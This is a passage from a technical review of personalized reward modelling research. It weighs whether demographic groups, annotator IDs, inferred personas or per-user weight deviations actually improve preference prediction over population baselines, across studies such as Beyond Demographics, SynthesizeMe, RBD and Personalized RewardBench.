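In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding demographic groups improves a model that already learns from individuals. They used 111,780 toxicity judgments by 5,002 annotators in the United States, about 22 from each. They started from an existing design in which the language model RoBERTa reads the comment and a separate output layer for each annotator predicts that person's label. Between RoBERTa and the output layers, they inserted a layer for each demographic group, such as an age band, which all annotators in the group share. They tested gender, age, education and sexual orientation separately.

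The extra layers add parameters, so Orlikowski and colleagues also trained a version that assigned annotators to groups at random while keeping the group sizes the same. The studies in the previous section lacked this random-cluster control. Each version was scored by macro-average F1. F1 combines precision (the share of texts labelled toxic that really are) and recall (the share of toxic texts the model finds), and the macro-average is the mean of the F1 scores for each class. For women, the score was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with them and 62.41 with random groups. For men, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63 in the same order. None of the differences was statistically significant for any attribute, and the random version had the highest average score for most groups.

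The null result concerns only what groups add to individual information, because the baseline already had an output layer for every annotator. The experiment had no shared model trained on everyone's labels, so it did not measure what groups add to a population baseline. A system that Gordon and colleagues published in 2022, trained on the same toxicity data, did benefit from group information, but Orlikowski and colleagues point out that its baseline predicted aggregated labels instead of individual ones. They also note that single attributes may be too coarse, since being a man may mean something different depending on a person's education.

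### When a profile works as an ID

Two years later Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, used combinations of attributes. They merged five datasets, in which annotators had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment, into a collection called DEMo. It holds 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 annotators, all with a recorded age, gender, race and education. The model was Llama 3 8B, to which they attached a prediction layer of the kind that reward models use. They trained it with four kinds of input:

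- the text alone;
- the text and the annotator's four attributes, written out in words;
- the text and an arbitrary number that identifies the annotator;
- the text, the number and the attributes.

The annotator-ID baseline gives the model only an arbitrary number for each annotator, so whatever the model learns from that number comes from the annotator's own labels in the training data. This baseline shows how much a model can gain from knowing who is answering without being told what kind of person they are.

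The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in two ways. In the instance split, the test texts are new but the annotators also appear in training. In the annotator split, the test annotators are new. The researchers trained each configuration with 30 random seeds.

On the instance split, adding annotator attributes to the text improved predictions in all five tasks. Adding the annotator's ID instead improved them much more, and adding attributes to the ID made no substantial difference. On the annotator split, which tests on annotators absent from the training data, the gains from attributes were negligible. An ID is expected to fail for new annotators, but attributes should still help if the model has learned how groups judge.

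Rare profiles explain why the two splits give different results. In the intimacy data, the most common profile, white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, covers 16 of 261 annotators. Others, such as Pacific Islander men aged 45 to 49 with a high-school education or less, cover only one, so they work like an ID. Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators whose profile was unique in the test set with those who had the most common profiles. Attributes helped most for annotators with unique profiles and brought no consistent gain for those with common ones.

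The squared-error calculation from the first section shows how this happens. Split a user's deviation from the population average into a part that the whole group shares, with variance g, and a personal part, with variance p, so that s = g + p. Suppose the group baseline predicts the average of its estimates for the n members whom it saw in training, and each estimate has error variance t. For one of those members, the expected gain over the population model is

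g + (p − t) / n.

Only the first term measures what the group has in common. The second arises because the member's own data are part of the group average, and it grows as groups shrink. With g = 0.1, p = 0.9 and t = 0.3, the gain is 0.106 in a group of 100, 0.4 in a group of two and 0.7 for someone alone in a group. The last figure equals s − t, the gain of a separate model for each user. For a new member of the group the gain is instead

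g − (p + t) / n,

which is 0.088 in a group of 100 but −1.1 in a group of one, where the model applies one person's taste to a stranger. (A model that shrinks small groups towards the population average would lose much less and end up near zero.) A large gain for annotators in the training set that disappears for new ones is thus the mark of profiles acting as IDs. Random groups of the same size detect it too. They gain (s − t) / n, so the real groups beat them by g(1 − 1/n), which contains nothing but shared group taste.

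Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that the result for rare profiles could have another explanation, since people with unusual profiles may have had experiences that shape their judgments more strongly. The failure on new annotators is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model can hardly learn what a rare background implies from one example. All the annotators were American, and the replication on a second model, Mistral 7B, covered only two of the five tasks. The paper also cites a contrary 2023 result from Fleisig and colleagues, who found that demographics improved predictions while IDs did worse than the text alone.

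Long demographic profiles can identify individuals. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) measured how many respondents to a Pew Research Center survey could be singled out by their answers. Four demographic fields singled out 0.1% of respondents, and all 15 singled out 95%. Eight answers to other questions singled out 18% on their own and 90% when combined with only four demographic fields. A reward model trained on a short profile and a short history may therefore receive enough information to identify nearly every user, even if the profile alone would identify almost none.

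### A result in favour of demographics

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reached the opposite conclusion, partly from the toxicity data in the 2023 study. They used many attributes together, including education, political ideology, age, gender, race and sexuality. Their method turns an annotator's profile into a vector and trains it with a contrastive loss, which pulls two annotators' vectors together when they give the same text the same label and pushes them apart when they disagree. The model then combines this vector with a representation of the text. F1 in this study covers only the hateful or toxic class.

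| Model | Hate speech F1 | Toxicity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| A separate output layer for each annotator | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Text and attributes as yes/no indicators | 0.687 | 0.616 |
| Text and attributes encoded as text | 0.699 | 0.628 |
| Text and contrastive profile vector | 0.725 | 0.645 |

The gain over the text-only model is 31 points on hate speech and 16 on toxicity, but that model is a poor population baseline. Zhang and Çöltekin trained it on majority-vote labels and scored it on individual ones, so it differs from the demographic models in its training labels as well as its input. It also seems to have learned almost nothing. When it labelled a text hateful, it was right 43.8% of the time, barely above the 42.6% of test labels that were hateful. Labelling every text hateful would have scored an F1 of 0.60, compared with its 0.415, and labelling every text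 toxic would have scored 0.62, compared with its 0.486.

The text-only model's low scores in the main results come at least partly from its text encoder, Sentence-BERT. With RoBERTa instead, the same design scored 0.702 on hate speech and 0.613 on toxicity. The best demographic model improves on these scores by 2.3 points on hate speech and 3.2 on toxicity, about 7% and 20% of its gains over the Sentence-BERT version. Scores vary by one or two points between runs, and individual labels might have improved the text-only model further. The demographic model may well still have some advantage, especially on toxicity.

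There was no annotator-ID baseline either. The closest was the model with a separate output layer per annotator, but each layer was trained only on its own annotator's labels, roughly 20 or fewer. Adding the ID to the input of a shared model, as in *Beyond Demographics*, is a stronger test. That test matters here because the profiles are so detailed. For hate speech, the categories in the results allow over 20,000 combinations, and there were 2,316 annotators, so many of them probably had a unique profile. The researchers split the data by text, and all but one of these annotators appeared in the training set. In the toxicity data, about a third of the test annotators were not in the training set, but results for them are not reported separately.

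Zhang and Çöltekin attribute the 2023 null result to the study's design. They argue that the per-annotator layers could not learn meaningful patterns from about 20 labels each, and that single attributes left out the combinations that matter. Label counts give the first point some support. Annotators in DEMo gave more than 40 labels on average in four of the tasks and about 350 in the fifth, so a model can learn more from each annotator's ID, while attributes let annotators with few labels share data. Groups may therefore help more when there is little information about each person. The second point is harder to accept as it stands, because *Beyond Demographics* combined attributes and found little benefit for people with common profiles. Scoring the 2026 models on new annotators would do much to settle the matter.

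### Demographics in reward models

The demographic comparison for reward models comes from *SynthesizeMe!* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers also built a benchmark, PersonalRewardBench (not the similarly named Personalized RewardBench), from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. They kept users with at least five comparisons, had GPT-4o mini rate which questions left room for personal taste, and then kept only the response pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. This left 723 PRISM users with 16,705 comparisons and 131 Chatbot Arena users with 1,338. Only PRISM records demographics.

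SynthesizeMe prompts a language model to explain some of a user's past choices, discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction, and keeps the set that best predicts the same user's other choices. It writes a persona from these explanations, then selects the past choices that help most as examples. The method infers a profile from behaviour instead of asking the user for one. The table gives pairwise accuracy on PRISM for three sizes of the Llama model. In the first four rows, the model acts as a judge and uses the information in its prompt. The last two rows are reward models that Ryan and colleagues fine-tuned on the pooled preferences.

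| Condition | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no user information | 51.65% | 52.80% | 54.35% |
| Judge with demographics | 54.95% | 54.06% | 53.89% |
| Judge with inferred persona | 51.12% | 53.66% | 53.84% |
| Judge with selected past choices | 51.70% | 54.93% | 57.76% |
| Fine-tuned shared model | 61.66% | 64.29% | 63.50% |
| Fine-tuned model with inferred persona | 61.53% | 63.11% | 64.03% |

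The 95% confidence intervals are about ±1.2 points for the judges and ±1.7 for the fine-tuned models. Demographics helped the 3B judge by 3.3 points, the 8B judge by 1.3 and the 70B judge not at all. The inferred persona alone did no better than demographics at any size. With a persona-writing prompt that Ryan and colleagues had optimized on the 70B model, the 8B judge reached 54.95%, still within the margin of error. Past choices did 3.9 points better than demographics at 70B, about the same at 8B and 3.3 points worse at 3B.

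Ryan and colleagues conclude that a user's interactions are more useful than demographics. For the largest model, this is a fair reading if "interactions" means the user's actual choices, not the persona. They also note that other personalized reward models beat the demographic judge by up to 4.17 points, but part of that gap could come from training, since those models were trained on preference data and the judge was not.

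*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the main comparison over five runs with 8B and 70B models. Demographics added 0.4 and 0.1 points, less than one standard error, while past preferences added 3.7 and 3.0. In a smaller test on 15% of the PRISM data, OpenAI's o3 model was 62.4% accurate with no user information, 63.3% with demographics and 64.2% with the instructions that users had written for their ideal AI system. Sign-up forms may be more useful if they ask people what they want from an AI system rather than for their demographics.

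The fine-tuned shared model beat every judge at every size, usually by a wide margin, without any information about the user. Adding inferred personas to it changed accuracy by −0.1, −1.2 and +0.5 points. At 70B, the one size where personas helped, the gain was 9.7 points over the judge without user information and 0.5 points over the fine-tuned shared model, so about 5% of the gain remains against the stronger baseline. This share probably looks smaller than it otherwise would because the benchmark keeps only pairs on which language-model judges disagree, which holds the accuracy of such judges close to 50%.

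The obvious missing experiment is to fine-tune a reward model on the pooled preferences with demographics in its input. A prompted judge is a weak substitute because it can rely only on what the language model already associates with each demographic label. Wang, Shan and Ku measured how wrong such associations can be. They asked eleven open language models to answer survey questions as particular respondents, given eight of each respondent's earlier answers. Adding the person's real demographic profile reduced the prediction error for individuals by only 3% on one survey and 1% on another, and adding someone else's profile did not help.

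The prompted models also reproduced differences between groups poorly. On the Pew survey, even with the right profile, the median model reproduced 42% of the clear differences, while a logistic regression fitted to other respondents' answers reproduced 82% from the same inputs. For example, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists were more likely to say so. A group baseline should therefore learn each group's preferences from data, as the population baseline does. On PRISM it would also need coarse groups. Zhang, Lin and colleagues' demographic prompt covers nine attributes, including employment, marital status, religion and location, and with participants from so many countries, most of these profiles are probably unique.

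### Reading the three steps

The table assumes a population, a group and a personalized model that all train on the same data.

| Group model against population model | Personalized model against group model | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Better | No better | The group shares a preference, provided the gain also holds for new users |
| No better | Better | Tastes vary between individuals in ways the recorded attributes do not predict |
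| Better | Better | Groups differ, and so do the people within them |
| Better | Worse | There is too little data per user, and pooling within groups makes up for some of it |
| No better | No better | Users agree, the responses are too alike, or the models failed to learn |

In the first and third rows, part of the group's gain may be an ID effect, so testing on new users or against random groups matters there. Groups may still differ in the second row, as in the formality example, where a 15-point gap between women and men did not improve accuracy. If the personalized model reads a history, its gain in the second and third rows could come from the user's tastes or from the topics in the history. A positive control can help with the last row.

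The order in which group and individual information are added affects how much of the improvement is attributed to each. When a model learns from a person's own labels first, those labels already reflect whatever the person shares with others of the same age or gender, so adding the group afterwards brings nothing new, as both Orlikowski studies found. When the group comes first, the improvement from everything its members share is attributed to the group, and only the rest is attributed to the individual. The second order is more useful for deciding whether to store personal histories, because it measures what they add to group information, which is usually cheaper to collect.

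## Splitting each user's weights into a shared and an individual part

The comparisons so far set a personalized model against a separate baseline, so the two could differ in tuning or training data as well as in personalization. Eldagla and colleagues' Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) avoids this by building the baseline into the personalized model. Each user's weights are the sum of a shared term and a personal deviation. Setting every deviation to zero leaves a population baseline with the same embeddings, reward directions and training data. The change in accuracy measures what the personal part contributed.

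### Why LoRe needs two directions for opposite tastes

RBD revises LoRe, which computes user u's reward as e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u, where e(x, y) is a frozen embedding, the columns of V are K shared reward directions, and w_u contains the user's K weights. LoRe requires these weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so each user's reward direction is a weighted average of the shared ones.

Suppose LoRe has only one direction, v, which tracks warmth. The only weight that meets both conditions is 1, so every user gets the same reward, and LoRe becomes an ordinary shared model that cannot represent someone who dislikes warmth. Adding −v as a second direction solves this, because weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give the reward 0.6v, and weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give −0.6v. RBD allows negative weights, so it can represent both users with v alone, using weights of 0.6 and −0.6.

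Eldagla and colleagues checked this on artificial users with planted, often opposed tastes. With one direction, LoRe scored 50.9% and RBD 89.0%. With two directions, LoRe reached 88.8%. LoRe's constraint therefore means it needs more directions than RBD to represent the same tastes.

### The population term and the deviation

RBD writes each user's weights as w_u = w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u belongs to user u. For a pair of responses, let Δ be the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. With |D| pairs and N users, RBD minimizes

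−(1/|D|) Σ log σ(Δᵀ V(w̄ + δ_u)) + λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + (λ_δ / N) Σ ‖V δ_u‖².

The first sum runs over pairs and is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The last sum runs over users and penalizes large deviations. This pulls each user towards the population, as the shrinkage described in the first section does. The two λ values set the strength of the penalties.

The penalties also determine how shared tastes are split between w̄ and the δ_u, because moving the same amount from every δ_u into w̄ changes no prediction. At the minimum, the average of V δ_u equals (λ_pop / λ_δ) V w̄. In the tuned configuration that Eldagla and colleagues use to interpret the model, λ_pop is 0.01 and λ_δ is 10, so the average deviation is a thousandth of the population direction. Nearly everything users have in common is in w̄, so the model without deviations is a fair population baseline.

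The individual columns of V have no fixed meaning, because multiplying V by any invertible matrix and the weights by its inverse leaves every reward unchanged. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only the population direction V w̄ and the user directions V(w̄ + δ_u), which this transformation does not change.

### Rerunning LoRe

For the main comparison, Eldagla and colleagues sampled 200 users from the English-language data in Community Alignment, each with at least 50 usable pairs (median 225). They held out whole conversation turns, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. The embeddings came from Skywork-Reward, an open reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Its own scoring head served as the generic model and scored 64.0%. Over five random seeds and ranks (values of K) of 5 and above, LoRe scored 3.2 points below the generic model and RBD scored 3.0 points above it.

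Overfitting explains most of the 6.2-point gap. LoRe reached 99.5% accuracy on its training pairs but about 61% on the test pairs, while RBD reached 72.5% and 67%. The rank-1 results support this. At rank 1, LoRe has no personal part and RBD's contributed almost nothing, yet LoRe scored 0.4 points below the generic model and RBD scored about 3 points above it. That difference must come mainly from how the two methods fit the shared direction.

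The comparison was also somewhat unfavourable to LoRe. Eldagla and colleagues turned off an optional penalty in the released code that pulls the basis towards the pretrained scoring head. They regard this as the best setting for LoRe, and it matches the objective in LoRe's paper. But the pretrained head beat LoRe on these data, so a stronger pull towards it would probably have raised LoRe's score. RBD's penalties, by contrast, were chosen through a 33-run search.

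*LoRe* reports much higher accuracies than this rerun. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the difference to a bug in LoRe's released preprocessing code, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers that outside readers cannot check. By their account, the code stored the chosen response as plain text but the rejected response as a Python list, so the rejected text reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks, and a model could pick the winner from the punctuation. After they formatted both responses the same way and dropped 151 of the 12,999 turns because they had no rejected response, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, level with the generic model.

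This explanation does not fully fit the published figures. LoRe's reported accuracy on PRISM is 71.0%, not 98%. The paper's shared model is a linear function of the same kind of embedding, so it should have picked up the brackets too, but it scored only 62.5%. Either the published runs used different code or settings from the released version, or something else contributed to LoRe's advantage over the shared model.

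Two other groups have rerun LoRe against a shared model. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the original experiment, with frozen Skywork embeddings, the same filter on PRISM users and 20 random splits. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, which introduces VRF, used a small language model (Qwen3 0.6B) instead. The TL;DR rows in the table are for 40 annotators, half of them in the training set with 100 comparisons each.

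| Data | Who ran LoRe | Generic model | Shared model | LoRe | LoRe minus shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | LoRe's developers | 58.0% | 62.5% | 71.0% | +8.5 |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 59.5% | 64.4% | 63.0% | −1.4 |
| PRISM | VRF's developers | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.0% | −0.1 |
| TL;DR | LoRe's developers | 56.8% | 60.0% | 65.6% | +5.6 |
| TL;DR | Cai and colleagues | 62.6% | 67.8% | 68.3% | +0.5 |
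| TL;DR | VRF's developers | 51.8% | 59.5% | 61.3% | +1.8 |

The surviving share is 8.5 / 13.0, or 65%, in LoRe's published PRISM figures, but zero or negative in both reruns. LoRe had fewer than four training examples per PRISM user on average, which makes a large personal gain hard to explain. On TL;DR, where each annotator supplied far more examples, LoRe kept a small advantage in both reruns, though the half-point advantage in Cai and colleagues' results is within the variation between splits.

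### What the personal terms add

Setting every deviation in RBD to zero changed held-out accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, or about six of the 9,010 test pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across ranks and seeds. The paper also reports the personal terms' own contribution as negative, so it is unclear which version scored slightly higher. RBD's 3.0-point gain over the generic model therefore comes from the shared direction, and the share due to individual deviations is zero within noise.

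At rank 1 the personal term can barely help. A positive total weight only rescales a user's scores, which never changes which of two responses scores higher. The deviation matters only if it makes the total weight negative, which reverses every choice. This happened for 13 of 1,000 fitted users. The higher ranks are a more meaningful test, and the result there was the same.

Eldagla and colleagues also ran a swap test. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, a user's own direction did about as well as a randomly chosen other user's. Shrinkage weakens this as evidence that users are alike. If a model multiplies each individual estimate by a factor c, the swap penalty from the first section falls from 2s to 2cs, which approaches zero as c does, however much users differ. In a related fit to 941 Community Alignment users, the per-user directions nearly coincided with the population direction,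 so swapping them could hardly have changed a prediction. It is therefore important to know whether shrinkage suppressed individual tastes.

Eldagla and colleagues varied λ_δ, the penalty on the deviations, from 0 to 16. The personal terms contributed nothing measurable at any value, including zero (−0.12 points, with a standard deviation of 0.24). But the deviations were still somewhat restrained at zero. Without the penalty, only λ_pop distinguishes w̄ from the deviations, so a fully converged fit would shift everything into the deviations, and removing them would cut accuracy to chance. Since accuracy barely moved, training must have stopped long before that point. The researchers stop training when the validation objective levels off, which probably restrained the deviations in place of the penalty. This is a reasonable restraint, since longer training had stopped helping on held-out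 data.

Users with plenty of data showed no gain from the personal terms. This was true of both the 141 users with at least 200 pairs and the 37 with at least 250.

The shared direction generalized across users but not across datasets. Eldagla and colleagues fitted it separately to two non-overlapping halves of the 941 users. The direction from one half predicted the other half's held-out choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for that half's own direction. But the shared direction from PRISM scored only 59.8% on Community Alignment, below the generic model's 63.6%. A population baseline therefore needs training data from the same source as the personalized model.

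### Adapting to 60 new users

Personalized reward models of this kind are meant to adapt quickly to new users. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, the PReF paper, claims that about ten answers are enough to infer a new user's reward. Eldagla and colleagues tested adaptation by fitting V and w̄ on 140 Community Alignment users, freezing both, and learning only a new δ_u for each of the other 60. The generic model scored 63.8% on these 60 users. The table averages three seeds, and its ± values are the paper's values for the difference.

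| Comparisons from each new user | Population direction | After adaptation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The population direction beat the generic model by 2.9 points on users it had never trained on, almost the same gain as for users in the training data. Adaptation never improved on the population direction, and with five or ten comparisons it did about a point worse, probably because it fit noise.

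That loss depends on the adaptation procedure as well as on the users. According to the calculation in the first section, an estimate with the right amount of shrinkage never has a larger expected error than the population model. A well-tuned procedure should therefore roughly tie with the population direction even when five comparisons contain almost no information. Losing a point suggests that the penalty was too weak for so little data.

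The test also depends on what the model learned from the first 140 users, because adaptation can only combine the eight or so directions already in V. If training found no useful deviations among those users, most of V probably contains little beyond its starting values, and adaptation could not fit a new user with distinctive tastes. More generally, *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) states that personalization in models with a shared representation and per-user weights is efficient only if the users' weights together cover the reward directions along which a change could alter the best response. If users barely differ in some direction, the model cannot learn that direction from them.

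### Planting preferences to test the method

Eldagla and colleagues used two positive controls to test whether RBD could have found individual tastes in these data.

The first control has 60 artificial users. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,200 responses to 60 prompts, varying each response along one of ten mostly stylistic concepts. Each artificial user likes a few concepts and dislikes a few others, and all users judge the same responses. Users disagree on 37% of the distinct response pairs. On one split, the generic model scored 48.0%, a single direction fitted to everyone scored 52.2%, and each user's own direction scored 91.1%. Each user's own direction beat another user's by 33 points on that split and by an average of 40 points over four seeds, compared with about zero on the real data. But RBD matched only about half of the users to the right planted direction, because predicting choices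 well does not require telling similar users apart.

The second control plants a preference in PRISM itself. The researchers chose a direction in the embedding space, removed the existing preference along it from each real pair, and added an artificial one so that half of the users liked what the other half disliked. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 53.9% without the planted signal to 82.7% with it. Each user's own direction reached 87.7%, while a single direction for everyone stayed at 57.3%, as expected with opposite preferences. PRISM's small number of pairs per user is therefore enough to recover some individual preferences.

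This control is limited because it planted only strong preferences. The weakest nonzero signal was half the median length of a real embedding difference. Embeddings here have 4,096 dimensions, so if a real difference were spread evenly over all directions, its typical component along any one of them would be 1/√4096, or about 1.6% of its length. The planted preference was roughly 30 times as large. Real embedding differences are not spread evenly, so the true ratio is probably smaller, but the planted preference still dominates the comparison. Testing strengths between zero and one half would have shown the weakest taste that RBD can detect, which matters more for interpreting the null result.

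Both controls also satisfy RBD's assumptions by construction. The planted tastes are linear directions in the same frozen embeddings that RBD uses, and in the first control the researchers discarded pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent. The controls therefore show that the fitting procedure works when those assumptions hold, but not whether real tastes take that form. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that weaker or differently encoded preferences may remain in the data.

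### How much individual taste the null result rules out

Even real differences in taste add little to pairwise accuracy. An accuracy of 67% is consistent with shared score gaps centered on zero with a standard deviation of about 1. Suppose a user's personal taste adds a term with standard deviation p to each gap. This term changes the predicted winner only when it is larger than the shared gap and has the opposite sign. For small p, knowing the term exactly would raise accuracy by about 0.1p², which is the density of shared gaps near zero (0.4) times p²/4.

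A personal term of 0.5 turns an even choice into 62 to 38, and a term of 0.25 turns it into 56 to 44. Knowing the personal terms perfectly is worth about 2.5 points if their standard deviation is 0.5, but only about 0.6 points if it is 0.25.

A model must also estimate the user's taste from limited data. In a Bradley–Terry model, estimating a single weight from n comparisons leaves an error variance of at least 4/n if the weight's feature has a variance of 1. This minimum is 0.03 for the median Community Alignment user, who had about 135 training pairs, and 0.27 for a user with 15 pairs, about the number per user in PRISM. With ideal shrinkage, a model keeps a fraction p² / (p² + t) of the possible gain, where t is the error variance. For p = 0.25, it keeps 68% on Community Alignment and 19% on PRISM, or gains of roughly 0.4 and less than 0.2 points.

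With run-to-run variation of 0.19 points, the Community Alignment result is good evidence against personal tastes with p = 0.5 and only modest evidence against p = 0.25. The PRISM result provides little evidence about tastes that weak. These figures assume a taste along one direction that the model has already learned. Many weak tastes would add up to a larger gain, but the gain would be smaller if the model had to learn the directions.

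Cai and colleagues designed their method for this shortage of data. It learns starting weights that all users share, then adjusts them with one training step on each user's own comparisons, so the starting weights resemble w̄ and the adjustment resembles δ_u. On PRISM, it scored 64.9%, half a point above the shared model on the same embeddings. (Their headline figure of 65.3% uses newer embeddings, but the shared model's score does not.) Personalization may not account for the whole half-point. Their ablation study removes the learned starting weights, the extra emphasis on hard-to-predict users and the combination of reward functions, but it does not score the shared starting weights without the personal adjustment, which would be equivalent to RBD with its deviations set to zero.

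The frozen embeddings may also explain the null result. Skywork-Reward learned them while predicting a single score for everyone, so its training did little to encourage embeddings that preserve features some people like and others dislike. RBD's linear reward is also restrictive. If a user wants short answers to factual questions and long ones to personal questions, a linear model can represent that preference only if the embedding already encodes the interaction between question type and answer length.

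The VRF experiments relax both restrictions by fine-tuning the whole language model and placing a small non-linear network on top of it. On PRISM, LoRe still only tied with the shared model, at 60.0% against 60.1%. VRF, which represents each user as a probability distribution inferred from their past comparisons, scored 61.8%. Its gain over the shared model was 1.7 points, or 24% of its gain over the generic model.

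Part of this gain may come from VRF's training loss, which gives less weight to pairs on which its reward functions disagree. When trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss instead, VRF scored 58.2%, below the shared model. The shared model was trained only with the ordinary loss, so comparing it with the full VRF does not separate the effect of the new loss from that of the user's information. Training VRF with the new loss but the same fixed weights for every user would separate the two effects.

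Using only 200 people from Community Alignment is probably a minor problem, since the PRISM analysis used all 1,029 training users and the per-user directions were also close to the population direction in the 941-user fit. Restricting the data to English, which leaves out two thirds of the comparisons, seems more serious. The remaining sample probably has a much larger share of Americans, and it may have lost much of the disagreement that makes the dataset useful for studying personalization. PRISM has more national variety but too few pairs per user to detect weak tastes, so neither of RBD's datasets combines varied users with many comparisons from each.

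## Reward models scored without the user, or with another user's parameters

Eldagla and colleagues could switch off the personal part of their model because they had built it as a separate term. Most personalized reward models have no such term, but researchers can still withhold the user's profile or swap in another user's. By default, *Personalized RewardBench* tests reward models on personal preferences without giving them the profile or any other information about the user. The best models still pick the right response about three times out of four.

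### Pairs built from a user's stated needs

The benchmark has 2,830 questions about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, or society and culture, each from a different user. The questions come from an older dataset, LaMP-QA, which lists about five aspects that each asker wanted an answer to cover. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, this list along with the question and ten of the user's past posts. To get the chosen response, they told the model that the user expects these aspects. To get the rejected response, they told it that the user does not expect them and that it should avoid them.

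Both responses draw on the user's past posts, so a model can't succeed just by noticing which one addresses a persona, but the responses still differ in general quality. Human annotators rated every response from 1 to 5. For covering the user's aspects, the chosen responses averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. For factuality, relevance and helpfulness, the chosen responses averaged 4.9 to 5.0 and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.7. The chosen responses were ahead on all three general measures in every domain, by 0.3 to 0.7 points, although the researchers conclude that the responses differ only in how well they suit the user.

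The paper's example suggests where this gap comes from. A doctoral student bored with their research asks whether to tell their supervisor, and one of the listed aspects is communication with the supervisor. The rejected response has to avoid that aspect, so it recommends changing the focus of the project instead. Even a reader who knows nothing about the student can see that this doesn't answer the question.

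### Scores without a profile

The researchers leave the profile out of the main test because developers train standard reward models on prompts and responses alone. The table gives pairwise accuracy. PAL and VPL, personalized reward models that the researchers fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, also receive no profile here. The style classifiers see only features such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of words like "the" and "of", and the table shows the better of two such classifiers.

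| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| InternLM2 7B, a general reward model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| VPL, no profile | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| PAL, no profile | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| Style classifier | 65.0% | 64.5% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the user's aspects (oracle) | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

The researchers attribute the high scores without a profile to overlap between personal criteria and general quality. Many users want clear structure and practical advice, and general reward models already score these highly. The supervisor example fits this explanation, since most people would advise the student to talk to their supervisor.

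They then attribute the remaining gap of more than 20 points between the best scores and the oracle's to truly personal preferences. This probably overstates how much of the gap is personal. The oracle receives the list that Gemini used to write the responses, so it only has to check which response covers that list. Some aspects the other models missed may also be things that most people asking the same question would want. And a user's past posts may not contain enough information to predict the list, in which case no personalized model could get close to 98%.

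Style explains some of the accuracy too. The researchers treat 65% accuracy from style alone as evidence that style cannot separate the responses reliably, but guessing would give 50%. General reward models don't seem to depend on style, because their accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points after another model paraphrased every response. A personalized model trained on pairs made the same way might well learn these stylistic cues.

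Since adding the raw profile lowers the accuracy of off-the-shelf models, the researchers tried a "planner", a model trained to predict the list of aspects from the question and the user's past posts. Reward models given the planner's list recovered the lost accuracy and often beat their scores without a profile. However, the planner was trained on thousands of LaMP-QA questions, so it also learned what askers there usually want. Comparing it with a planner trained on the questions alone would separate that knowledge from what the past posts contribute, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

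### Why 50% is the wrong floor

The right baseline for measuring what a profile adds is the same model's accuracy without the profile, not 50%, because a model with no user information can score 70% or higher on this benchmark.

The researchers trained five personalized methods on Chatbot Arena comparisons, with and without a persona that a language model had summarized from each user's earlier questions. They used Llama models with three and eight billion parameters. The table shows how the choice of baseline changes three of the results.

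| Model and domain | Without persona | With persona | Gain over 50% | Gain over no persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL 8B, Lifestyle | 67.3% | 70.5% | 20.5 points | 3.2 points |
| GPO 3B, Society | 63.0% | 67.7% | 17.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Bradley–Terry 3B, Lifestyle | 71.2% | 68.6% | 18.6 points | −2.6 points |

Only 3.2 of VPL's 20.5 points (16%) depend on the persona, compared with 26% for GPO. The Bradley–Terry model appears to beat GPO when measured against a 50% floor, but the persona made the Bradley–Terry model less accurate. Each accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 points, though a smaller difference between two models can be reliable when they judge the same pairs.

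Averaged over all five methods and three domains, adding the persona raised the 8B models' scores by 2.1 points and lowered the 3B models' scores by 1.3. The best fine-tuned model in every domain was the 3B Bradley–Terry model without a persona, at 69.0%, 71.2% and 71.0%. The comparison is imperfect because the Bradley–Terry and SynthesizeMe versions without a persona still received some of the user's context. GPO has the cleanest control because its version without a persona received only the question and the responses. Adding the persona raised GPO's score by 1.5 points on average.

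A model's own score without a profile can also be too low a baseline. PAL had the largest gain, 7.4 points in the Lifestyle domain, from 49.3% to 56.7%. But InternLM2 7B scored 71.7% on the same pairs with no user information and no training on personalized data. Evaluations of PAL's gain should therefore report the best available score without user information alongside PAL's own.

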